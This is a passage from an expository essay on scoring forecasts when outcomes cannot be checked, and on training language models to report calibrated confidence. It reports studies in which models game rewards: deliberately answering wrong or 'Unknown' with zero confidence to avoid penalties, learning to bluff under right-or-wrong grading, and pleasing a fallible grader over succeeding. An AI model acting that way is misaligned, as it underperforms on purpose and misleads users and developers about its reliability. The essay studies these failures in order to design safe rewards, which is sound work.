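If Bob and Charlie say 0, Anna gains nothing by doing the modelling, so she should say 0 too. All three saying 0 is therefore an equilibrium. So is all three saying 100 million, or all three saying 500 million, but saying 0 takes the least work.

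Four assumptions together rule out the two lazier equilibria:

- Anna always does the serious modelling.
- Bob and Charlie know that someone in the tournament does, though they needn't know who.
- The prize is large enough to be worth the effort.
- Anyone who does the modelling expects everyone else who does it to reach the same answer.

Bob and Charlie can then win only by matching Anna, so they do the work too and all three say 500 million.

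This argument depends on the rule that all three answers must match, which lets a single hard worker block a match. She can't do this in a real tournament that scores people against a median. If eleven of the twelve people in each group say 0, both medians are 0 whatever the twelfth says, and the lazy equilibrium remains. Organisers therefore need most members of each group to be conscientious, and each group has to know that most of the other group is too.

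Karger and colleagues try to do this by choosing people with strong records who care about their reputations. They also suggest requiring forecasters to contribute to their team's discussion and having outside judges reward the best explanations. To stop friends on different teams from agreeing on an answer in advance, they would hide who is on each team or use more than two teams.

The fourth assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Two careful modellers can easily produce estimates for a century of pandemics that differ by a factor of ten, and each then has to guess which model the other will prefer.

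### A test on questions with answers

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions that would resolve at the end of the month, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new Covid cases in India. For each quantity, participants gave a middle estimate and four other figures that marked out a range. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained, in three randomly assigned groups:

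- In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the actual results would each win $100.
- In the reciprocal group, the same prizes would go to the five who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters.
- In the control group, five people would win $100 in a random draw.

The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better. The researchers had named the middle estimates as their main measure before they began.

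| Group | Error of middle estimates | Error of all five figures |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The reciprocal group clearly beat the control group on both measures. It matched the Brier group on the middle estimates but did slightly worse on all five figures (p = 0.03). The two groups spent about the same time on the survey and consulted similar numbers of sources.

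These results are encouraging for accuracy, but they don't show that reciprocal scoring produces well-calibrated ranges. The measure in the last column adds up the squared distance of each figure from the actual result. A forecaster could get the best expected value by giving the same best guess five times, so the measure penalises forecasters for reporting their uncertainty honestly. The reciprocal group seemed to do worse, perhaps because its typical range was wider than the Brier group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two.

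The panel's 17 superforecasters were also competing for prizes based on the actual results, so the reciprocal group was predicting people who had a direct incentive to be right. On a question with no answer, prizes couldn't depend on the outcome. The panel might then be less careful, and the people predicting it would have less reason to look for the truth.

### Thirteen policies against Covid

Karger and colleagues had already used the method on questions without answers. In the summer of 2020 they recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. Over two weeks the teams estimated how many Americans would die of Covid, and how many would die if the country immediately adopted each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Their bonuses depended on how close they came to the other team's median. These are some of their estimates for 2020:

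| Policy | Deaths prevented (median estimate) |
|---|---|
| Mask mandate, three-week stay-at-home order and free masks together | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 people | 22,250 |
| Mask mandate | 20,750 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 people | 7,500 |
| $20 billion prize for a vaccine | 0 |

The two teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). So the method produced a stable answer to the mask question within two weeks, when the government could still have used it.

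Agreement between the teams is weaker evidence that the answer was right, because everyone had access to the same published models and news reports and could have made the same mistakes. The forecasts of total deaths, which could be checked, were far too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 285,000, but about 379,000 people died. For 2021, the forecasters typically gave a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths, and the toll had reached about 317,000 by the end of September. They could still have been right about which policies worked best, since an error that affects every total may not change the ranking.

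Later studies partly support the ranking. Karger and colleagues cite research that found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, as the forecasters had expected. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters rated the best single policy. The tournament's stay-at-home order was stricter than many real ones, which may explain the difference.

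The blogger Scott Alexander discussed the study in *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) and doubted that a match with the research would prove much. He had looked into the question himself and judged one paper clearly the best. Forecasters who found the same paper could have copied its results. That would be a sensible way to answer, but teams that rely on the same paper don't produce independent estimates.

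### Pay for what a report reveals about other reports

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict what a group will say. Other peer-based scores are meant to get people to report what they have seen themselves, even when they expect others to have seen something different.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, consider buyers rating a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product satisfies 85% of buyers and a bad one satisfies 45%, so a random buyer has a 65% chance of being satisfied. A dissatisfied buyer should conclude that the product is probably bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If the website pays buyers for agreeing with the next rating, the dissatisfied buyer is more likely to be paid for lying and reporting satisfaction.

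Their solution, called peer prediction, is to turn each rating into a forecast of another buyer's rating:

1. If a buyer reports satisfaction, the website calculates a 71% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied too. If the buyer reports dissatisfaction, it calculates 54%.
2. It waits for the next buyer's rating and scores that probability with a proper scoring rule.
3. The dissatisfied buyer believes that the right figure is 54%. With the logarithmic score, an honest report has an expected score of −0.69 and a lie −0.75.

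The buyer now does best by being honest if the next buyer is honest too. This requires the website's operators to know the percentages and everyone to agree on them.

Dishonest equilibria remain, and they can score higher than honesty. If every buyer reports satisfaction regardless of experience, the website gives that report a 71% chance each time and it always occurs, for a score of −0.34. Honest buyers average −0.63. A group that can coordinate can therefore raise its score by submitting ratings that carry no information about its members' experiences.

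The scheme also fails if one person's experience has no bearing on another's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes an AI-assisted attempt to design payments for honest grading. The formula scored graders against a figure independent of what they had observed, so it couldn't reward honesty. The system's own reviewer rejected it.

In the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, people answer a question and predict how others will answer it. They earn points for accurate predictions and for choosing an answer that is more common than the group predicted. The organiser doesn't need to know any percentages in advance. If 30% of people say "yes" and the typical prediction was 20%, each "yes" earns the logarithm of 30/20, or 0.41, and each "no" earns the logarithm of 70/80, or −0.13.

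This scoring method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who likes an obscure film will usually expect it to be more popular than other people do. That person should therefore believe that the group underestimates the film's popularity and that saying "I like it" will earn points. The argument assumes that people start from the same expectations and differ only in what they have experienced.

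*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful. The researchers could verify this because they had planted the invented items.

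These guarantees generally concern the average score, so they assume that people don't mind risk. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) propose a stronger standard: honesty must give at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as lying does. Honesty would then be at least as good as lying for anyone who prefers more money to less. They found that no existing scheme met this standard without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for questions with two possible answers. Researchers also use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, as in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026).

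### A market that resolves itself

Most peer-based scores collect separate reports and leave someone else to combine them. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that does both jobs. It works like this:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and adds a new one.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
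3. When it closes, the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. Earlier traders gain if they moved the market towards it and lose if they moved the market away.
4. The last few traders receive a flat fee instead.

Suppose the market stands at 50% and a trader moves it to 70%. The payment is $100 × [r ln(0.7/0.5) + (1 − r) ln(0.3/0.5)], where r is the last forecast. If r is 80%, the trader earns about $17. If r is 40%, the trader loses about $17.

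The last trader's forecast serves as the reference because that trader has seen every earlier forecast and so should know the most. The flat fee is meant to stop traders near the end from manipulating the reference. Suppose a trader believes 70% but moves the market from 50% to 90%, and the next trader, who has no other information, trusts the report and repeats it. If the market then closes, the exaggeration earns $37, while an honest report of 70% would have earned $8. With enough well-informed traders in between, one false report has little effect on the last forecast. The number needed depends mainly on how much each trader knows.

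Random closing keeps traders from knowing who will get the flat fee. With a fixed closing date, the last few would know that their answers couldn't affect their pay and might not bother to think. If the organiser wants an average of 20 scored traders and 5 with a flat fee, the market should have a 1 in 25 chance of closing after each forecast. Every trader then has about an 82% chance of getting a score.

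Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium in this market. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves the forecast and nobody earns anything, so the lazy equilibrium in the product-rating example is no longer attractive. The proof needs two assumptions that may fail on the very questions people want such a market for.

It assumes a common prior, meaning traders would give the same probability if they had the same information. Experts on mask mandates or the risks of AI often share evidence and still disagree. A trader who expects the last forecaster to hold a different worldview has a reason to forecast according to that worldview instead of their own.

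The proof also assumes that the traders' evidence is independent once the truth is fixed. Two pollsters who interview separate random samples meet this condition, but ten traders who have read the same epidemiological model don't. If each treats the others' forecasts as fresh evidence, the market will become more confident without becoming more accurate. The usual theory of ordinary prediction markets makes the same assumption, but in those markets the outcome eventually exposes a shared mistake, whereas here the last trader may share it.

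Srinivasan and colleagues say that their design needs empirical tests, and that the few experiments with related methods have had mixed results.

### The expert whom nobody believes

Peer-based scoring can give a low score to someone who is right when everyone else is wrong. Even sensible forecasters who trust one another can end up ignoring what each of them knows.

Suppose a group of forecasters all expect a policy to save 20,000 lives. Each then reads a different unpublished study and gives it as much weight as that initial expectation. One forecaster's study puts the figure at 40,000, so she now expects the policy to save 30,000. Her pay depends on matching the others' forecasts.

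1. Her best guess is that the other studies average 30,000. The others would combine that with the initial 20,000 and believe 25,000 on average, so she should report 25,000.
2. If the others adjust their reports in the same way, their average will be 22,500, and she should report that.
3. Each further round of this reasoning halves the distance to 20,000. In the end everyone reports 20,000, and none of the studies has any effect.

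Srinivasan and colleagues note that paying for simple agreement elicits only what everyone already knows. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem in their mathematical model by assuming that forecasters have no initial expectation, so each relies entirely on new evidence. They also assume that forecasters care about the truth for its own sake. That motive helps, but a large prize can outweigh it. If the forecaster in the example and the others all care equally about being right and matching each other, she reports about 26,700. If they all care three times as much about matching, she reports 24,000. An organiser who raises the prize to encourage harder work may therefore also increase conformity.

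The Covid forecasters' accounts suggest that this happens to some extent. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven of the 19 said they had treated their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

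Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make private knowledge rare. Suppose a forecaster has found a useful article and thinks each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But one person's discovery won't change the team's median unless that person convinces most of the team. The calculation also applies less well to rare expertise than to an obscure article. If each person had only a 0.1% chance of knowing something, there would be a 95% chance that nobody on the team knew it.

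The truth serum can help an informed minority. Suppose 60% of people say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40% say it isn't. People who make the mistake expect nearly everyone to agree with them, and people who know that the capital is Canberra expect the mistake to be common, so the average prediction might be that only 25% will say "no". "No" is then more popular than expected, and it earns points although most people chose "yes". In *Surprising Popularity*, the economist Robin Hanson discusses this idea and points out an advantage over prediction markets: the organiser never has to learn the truth. The method works here because many people know the answer, whereas one expert among a hundred can't count on their answer being more common than the group predicted.

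In the self-resolving market, a lone expert can try to persuade later traders, but they see only the price. Suppose an expert moves the price from 20% to 90%, and the other traders assume this is a mistake and move it back to 25%. On the same scale as before, the expert loses $118. An expert who expects this would do better to move the price only to 25% and earn about 70 cents.

An employer who worries about losing knowledge that other forecasters lack can ask each forecaster for two numbers, one for what they believe and one for what they expect the others to say, and pay only for the second. The forecaster earns nothing for the first number, but also has no financial reason to distort it. If the two are far apart, the employer can ask why. If someone can establish the truth at an affordable price, random audits are safer than any peer-based score because an expert who is right still gets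 paid when everyone else disagrees.

### Let traders submit their evidence

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market in which traders can submit forecasts, evidence or both, so lone experts could show why they disagree. Later traders can examine the evidence, and the market can use it to settle the question.

The main example is the question of which of two AI models is better at a particular task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports any model that gets the question right. Once traders have submitted a set number of questions, the market calculates each model's success rate and draws the winner at random, giving better odds to the model with the higher rate.

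Hossain and colleagues prove that, with the random draw, traders can gain very little by misreporting their beliefs or holding back evidence. Suppose the market closes after 200 questions, with one model getting 70% right and the other 50%. With one possible setting of the formula, the first model has an 88% chance of winning, and one more correct answer would raise that chance by only about half a percentage point. The drawback is that the worse model would win 12% of the time. A formula that favoured the leader more strongly would pick the worse model less often but give each piece of evidence more influence.

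The market still needs someone to check that the evidence is genuine. Peer prediction doesn't suit this, because the people checking may also have bets on the result. Hossain and colleagues propose having a language model check each piece and letting anyone who disagrees put down a deposit to challenge its decision. The result then depends on the language model and on whoever rules on the challenges.

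This method suits comparisons between AI models because test questions are easy to produce and can count equally. Evidence about a mask mandate is much less uniform. Ten weak studies that share a flaw shouldn't outweigh one good experiment, but in a simple count they would. Someone would have to decide how much weight to give each study, and that judgement can be as hard to verify as the original question.

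## Training AI models to state confidence when answers can be checked

AI developers often don't need a substitute for the outcome, because they train models on many questions with known answers. A program can compare a model's solution to a sum with the right one, or run the model's code to see whether it works. Checkable tasks are those that a person or program can mark right or wrong during training. Their outcomes are plentiful, arrive within seconds and are rarely disputed. Rewarding honest confidence should therefore be easier here than in weather forecasting, but the usual reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence.

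### How right-or-wrong marking teaches guessing

Reinforcement learning trains a model by raising the probability of outputs that earn a higher reward. A common method works like this:

1. The model answers the same question several times, reasoning in words before each answer.
2. A grader, meaning the person, model or program whose verdict supplies the reward, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.
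3. Training makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times, with two correct guesses, three wrong guesses and three admissions that it doesn't know. If the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for anything else, the average is 0.25. Training makes the correct guesses more likely and discourages the admissions exactly as much as the wrong guesses. Over many questions, the model learns to guess, because only a guess can score above the average. The reward also doesn't discourage the model from sounding certain when it guesses.

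Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who bluff in an exam. They argue that the tests developers use to rank models, like exams, penalise admissions of ignorance, which gives developers a reason to keep training models to guess. They propose changing how those established tests are marked, because adding separate tests for false statements would leave the incentive in place.

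Models still give little warning when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers. Some questions left out essential context, such as what they referred to, and only 27 of 471 attempts to answer them mentioned the gap or stated an assumption about it. Right-or-wrong rewards would be expected to produce this pattern, but these figures can't show how much of the problem comes from them.

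### A reward that depends on stated confidence

Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence, q, with each answer. They then subtract the Brier penalty from the reward for correctness, so a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right:

- If it says 60%, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong. The expected reward is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36.
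- If it says 95%, it earns 0.9975 when right and −0.9025 when wrong. The expected reward is 0.6 × 0.9975 − 0.4 × 0.9025 = 0.2375.

The exaggeration lowers the expected reward by 0.1225, the square of 0.35, as the proof for the Brier score implies. A model that honestly reports its chance of success, p, has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), or p². This reward rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

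Damani and colleagues tested the reward on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one experiment they trained it on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and sometimes removed the paragraphs it needed. In another they trained it on mathematics. The "confidence gap" below is the average difference, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence.

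| Training | Accuracy in the training subject | Confidence gap | Accuracy in other subjects | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paragraph questions** | | | | |
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| None | 56.1% | 39 | 47.8% | 45 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 26 | 52.5% | 49 |
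| Reward with Brier penalty | 72.7% | 10 | 50.9% | 25 |

The right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse outside the training subject in both experiments. After training on paragraph questions, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy equalled its error rate (37 points in the training subject and 46 outside it), as it would if the model claimed 100% confidence every time.

The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on paragraph questions, while barely reducing accuracy. The model's Brier score on these questions fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model with the same accuracy that always gave 62% confidence would have scored about 0.24. Most of the improvement came from no longer giving answers with complete confidence, and only a small part came from giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

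Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced the gap from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had a gap of 9 points even when it skipped that analysis, so the reward mattered much more than the instructions.

A gap of more than 20 points in unfamiliar subjects is still large. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true. An institution that uses such a model for legal questions should check its calibration on legal questions, even if the developer has published excellent calibration figures for mathematics.

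### When it pays to fail on purpose

Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't influence the weather, a model that forecasts its own success also chooses the answer being scored. If its only reward is based on the Brier score, honestly stating 60% confidence brings an average penalty of 0.24, while deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence brings no penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

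Adding a reward for correctness prevents hacking only if that reward is large enough. Suppose a developer doubles the Brier penalty to emphasize calibration. On a question the model has a 40% chance of getting right, an honest attempt with 40% confidence now earns 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08 on average. The model does better by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. The same is true of any question it has less than a 50% chance of getting right.

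Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe. The main idea takes a few steps:

1. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. An honest model with probability p of being right expects p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p).
2. Under a proper scoring rule, a tiny change in the stated confidence around p makes no difference to the expected reward. If p itself rises slightly, the expected reward therefore changes at the rate f(p) − g(p).
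3. For a better chance of success never to reduce the expected reward, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one stated with the same confidence.
4. Confidence raises the reward for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones, so the difference is smallest at zero confidence. The developer only has to check that f(0) is at least g(0).

If the developer multiplies the Brier penalty by k, a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0. The model can't earn more by deliberately answering wrong as long as k is 1 or less, so Damani and colleagues set k to 1, the largest safe penalty. The logarithmic score doesn't have this protection by default because it gives a right answer at zero confidence an infinite penalty. A developer can still use it by giving it a small enough weight and ruling out confidences near 0% and 100%.

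Tan and colleagues also give a more intuitive way to construct safe rewards. It starts with a quiz that awards 1 point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The method combines many such quizzes with different thresholds, and the model enters every quiz whose threshold is below its stated confidence. Any weighted sum of these quizzes is a safe reward, and weights of 2(1 − t) reproduce the reward of Damani and colleagues exactly. A model that states 95% confidence enters quizzes where a wrong answer loses up to 19 points, but these weights make those quizzes count for little in the sum. By choosing other weights, a developer can penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence.

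The table shows how a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, performed on paragraph questions after training with different rewards.

| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus the logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
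| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unsafe rewards did proportionally the most damage on hard questions, where an honest attempt earned the least reward. Their effects varied a lot between subjects. On one collection of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero even on easy questions, and on another it made hardly any difference. Whether a model exploits an unsafe reward seems to depend partly on whether it happens to discover how during training.

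Some of the hacked answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user could easily mistake this for honesty about a hard question, and a developer who looks only at calibration could miss the problem. Comparing the model's accuracy with that of a model trained only on correctness would reveal it.

Even a safe reward can lower accuracy, because the proof applies to the best possible model, which training may not produce. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the mathematics experiment with the reward of Damani and colleagues. Accuracy was 54.8%, compared with 56.9% under a right-or-wrong reward. On a model from a different family, it was 52.1%, compared with 59.5%. Lee and Lee recovered much of the loss by also asking the model for its confidence in its reasoning. This reduced the confidence gap in other subjects too, from 20 points to 16 on the first model and from 28 to 19 on the second.

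In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to give three answers with a separate confidence for each, as a doctor might list three possible diagnoses. The confidence gap for the first answer was 1 point in medicine but 37 in programming. On difficult trivia questions, the model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time.

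### Learning from events that have already happened

A developer can train a model to forecast world events without waiting for the outcomes, by using events that are already over. A language model has little or no information about events after its training data ends. If an election took place after that date and the developer gives the model only news from before the vote, the model can make a real forecast and be scored immediately. People can't be trained this way on major events because they already know the outcomes.

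Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events days or weeks away, with forecast dates between July 2024 and January 2025. A separate model with access to later news determined the outcomes without seeing the forecasts. The reward was the logarithmic score alone. On a mathematics problem, this reward would encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose and report low confidence, but it is safe here because the model can't influence the events it forecasts.

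They then tested the model on later questions. On 293 that people had written for Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its confidence gap fell from 22 points to 10. Before training, it had barely beaten the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. It also overtook a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211. Training didn't have to wait for outcomes, because the more than 5,000 scored forecasts came from seven months of events whose results were already known.

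A developer can get more forecasts from each event by asking about it on several dates. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks this way, and training on several dates worked better than training on one. The extra forecasts show the model how evidence accumulates, but they aren't independent, because all forecasts about an event are scored against the same outcome.

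Ye and colleagues also found that dividing each reward by the spread of rewards within its group, as many training programs do, can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule. Suppose the right probability is 70% and the model's forecasts cluster around that figure. Their Brier scores are closer together if the event happens than if it doesn't, so dividing by the spread gives too much weight to the cases where it happens. Their formula implies that training will push the forecasts towards 84%, and that once they get there, the target will move to 93%. The remedy is to keep subtracting the group's average but not divide by the spread. In their experiments, the division worsened the probabilities but hardly changed how often the model's favoured outcome came true, so a developer who checked only accuracy wouldn't have noticed the problem.

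### Keeping later information out

This training depends on keeping the outcomes of past events from the model. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 Metaculus questions and found that telling them to ignore what they knew did not make them forecast past events as they would events with unknown outcomes. The events therefore have to come after the model's training data ends, and any search tool must return only what was available on the forecast date.

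The second condition is surprisingly hard to meet. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, used Google's date filter to look for pages about 393 questions that had already resolved. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after the cutoff, and for 41% a page gave away the answer. They identify four causes:

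- A site had updated an old page. A missile database from 2017, for example, listed launches up to 2023.
- An old article carried links to recent news. One from 2016 displayed a headline about a missile launch in December 2023.
- A page gave the wrong date for its last update.
- A page revealed the answer by omission. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 mentioned no war, so a model could infer that none had occurred by 2024.

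Pages that leak the answer can greatly improve a model's score. On 93 questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, a model that saw only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.242, about the same as with no pages. Its score improved to 0.108 when it saw the pages that contained major clues. *LEAF* (2026) gives an example in which one article from September 2025 raised a model's forecast about an event from 0% to 92%, although the forecast date was in June.

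Even a page published before the cutoff date can leak information if later events affect its search ranking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search for "October 7" restricted to pages from before 2022. Articles about conflict in the Middle East ranked high, although the date became closely linked with that subject only after the Hamas attack on Israel in 2023.

Leaked answers inflate a model's test scores, and in training they also teach it the wrong skill. The model gets more reward for finding the answer than for weighing evidence, and it learns to state near-certainty, which is justified when the answer has leaked. It would then probably be overconfident about events that have not yet happened.

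Developers can reduce the danger by limiting the forecaster's searches to a frozen archive. *FutureSim* (2026) pairs dated articles with a search model that finished training in mid-2025, before the events in its questions. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) instead uses a language model to screen live web pages before the forecaster sees them. Developers should also audit the material that reaches the forecaster. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that 8 of its 1,024 background summaries contained the market price at the time of the forecast or a figure close to it, too few to explain the trained models' lead over an older model.

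### A test on Polymarket questions

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model run its own searches during training, with three layers of filters against leaks. They trained it on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions and kept another 265 for testing. Each forecast was dated 7 to 90 days before the question resolved, when the market price was between 10% and 90%. They hid that price from the model because models that can see it mostly copy it.

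Training reduced the model's confidence gap from 18.5 points to 12.8 and raised the share of questions it forecast from 79% to nearly 100%. The reward was 1 minus the Brier score for a forecast and 0.55 for no forecast. An honest forecast of 50% received 0.75, so the model could always expect a higher reward from an honest forecast than from giving none.

Afifi and colleagues emphasise that the trained model beat four leading commercial ones. Its Brier score was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 and worse scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The lead over Opus is far too small to be meaningful on 265 questions. The commercial models were also not the strongest available when the study appeared in October 2026, since both Claude models dated from late 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026.

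All five models did slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would have scored by always saying 50%. The market's own prices scored about 0.19. The study is decent evidence that training can improve calibration on real events, but it doesn't show that the trained model forecasts them well.

### Waiting one day at a time

Nobody can leak an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a system that trains models on live events and waits only a day for the results:

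1. Each day the system collects about 2,000 questions from 72 websites and keeps 500. One asked whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F on a certain date.
2. At 8 p.m. the model searches the web and gives a probability for each. The system stores the forecasts and the steps that led to them.
3. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, the system looks up the results, adds the Brier scores to the stored forecasts and updates the model.

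Over eight days, the accuracy, Brier scores and calibration of three small models generally improved. But the models could look up prediction-market prices, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to copy those prices.

On average, about 36% of the questions had no available result at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. This could bias the forecasts if one answer tends to appear sooner than the other. Suppose 30% of events happen, and the system finds results for 90% of the events that happen but only 50% of those that don't. It will then have results for 62% of the questions, and 44% of those results will be "yes". The reward would train the model to forecast 44% when the true chance is 30%. Checking again a few days later would help, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their system wastes useful outcomes by checking only once.

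If a model is updated every day, a reward that arrives after three months applies to forecasts made by a much earlier version, and the current model may no longer make the same mistakes. Live training therefore works best for short-range questions, while replaying past events can cover somewhat longer ones.

### What the past can't teach

Replay removes the wait for outcomes, but only for forecasts that look no further ahead than the time since the model's training data ends. In December 2026, a developer can train a model whose data ends in December 2025 on forecasts up to a year ahead, but not on ten-year ones, because the data already covers most of those ten years. Training on twenty-year forecasts would require a model with no training data from the last twenty years. Replay also can't supply outcomes for kinds of events that have never happened, such as the disasters that risk analysts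 fear later this century.

The historical record also can't show what would have happened if the model had acted. A model can practise forecasting whether a company will lose customers in the next year, because the record shows whether it did. If the model is running the company, its own decisions help determine the result, and the record shows only what followed from the decisions people actually made.

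A simulator can supply those missing outcomes. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had 16 models manage purchasing at a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 days. The agents (models that take actions as well as answer questions) ordered stock each morning and kept notes. Some mistakes took weeks to show. In most runs, a restaurant that didn't receive its full order gradually ordered less, and when shelves were empty, the agents couldn't see how much walk-in customers would have bought.

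Only three models made more profit on average than a simple fixed buying rule, which earned $6,412. GPT-6 Astra did best with $7,749, Gemini 4 Carbon finished less than $50 behind it, and Claude Fable 5.2 made $7,275. All three were among the most capable models in November 2026. A scripted expert earned $10,795.

The agents often didn't act on their own forecasts or diagnoses. Bansal and colleagues examined 136 cases in which a model had written a sales forecast for a product. In 107 of them, it stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. In 323 other runs, customers reacted to missed deliveries. The agent linked falling orders to its own failures in 69 of these runs, but in only 12 did it both make that link and protect all its customers within three days. An institution that rewards accurate forecasts shouldn't assume that an agent will act on them.

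Bansal and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by restarting the simulator from saved mornings in other models' runs. From each morning, the model played out the remaining 5 to 30 days four times, and a continuation earned a reward only if it finished with more profit than the original run. On a business that wasn't in its training, the model's average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495, but the standard error of the difference was $1,133, so this could be luck. The change in its consistency was clearer, as it withdrew protection from customers about once per run, compared with almost six times before training. It identified the effects of empty shelves about as often as before.

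This reward didn't depend on stated confidence. A developer could change that by asking the agent how likely its plan is to make a profit and scoring the answer at the end of the run. But an agent can predict failure and then cause it, so the reward for profit would have to be large enough that deliberate bankruptcy never earned a higher total reward. The agent's confidence would also be calibrated to the simulator's customers, and real customers may leave sooner or be more forgiving.

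## Training AI models when success cannot be checked

A developer can't mark a research plan right or wrong within the seconds a training step allows. A long report may depend on one misread source that would take a reader days to find. Code can pass every test and still fail months later, when a customer does something nobody thought to test. Developers can still train models on such work, but a grader then bases the reward on how good the work looks, not on whether it succeeded.

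### What a fallible grader rewards

Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of its research tasks. Its grader accepts 95% of the successes, but also 90% of the failures, because they are polished. The developer asks the model for its confidence and scores that confidence against the grader's verdict.

1. The model succeeds and the grader accepts the work 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% of the time.
2. The model fails and the grader accepts the work anyway 0.4 × 0.90 = 36% of the time.
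3. The grader therefore accepts 93% of the work.

A proper scoring rule rewards the model for predicting the grader's verdict, so the best report is 93%. Under the Brier score, an honest report of 60% would increase the model's expected penalty by 0.33², or about 0.11, on every task. The grader's approval is also almost no evidence of success, since only 57 of every 93 accepted pieces of work (61%) succeed.

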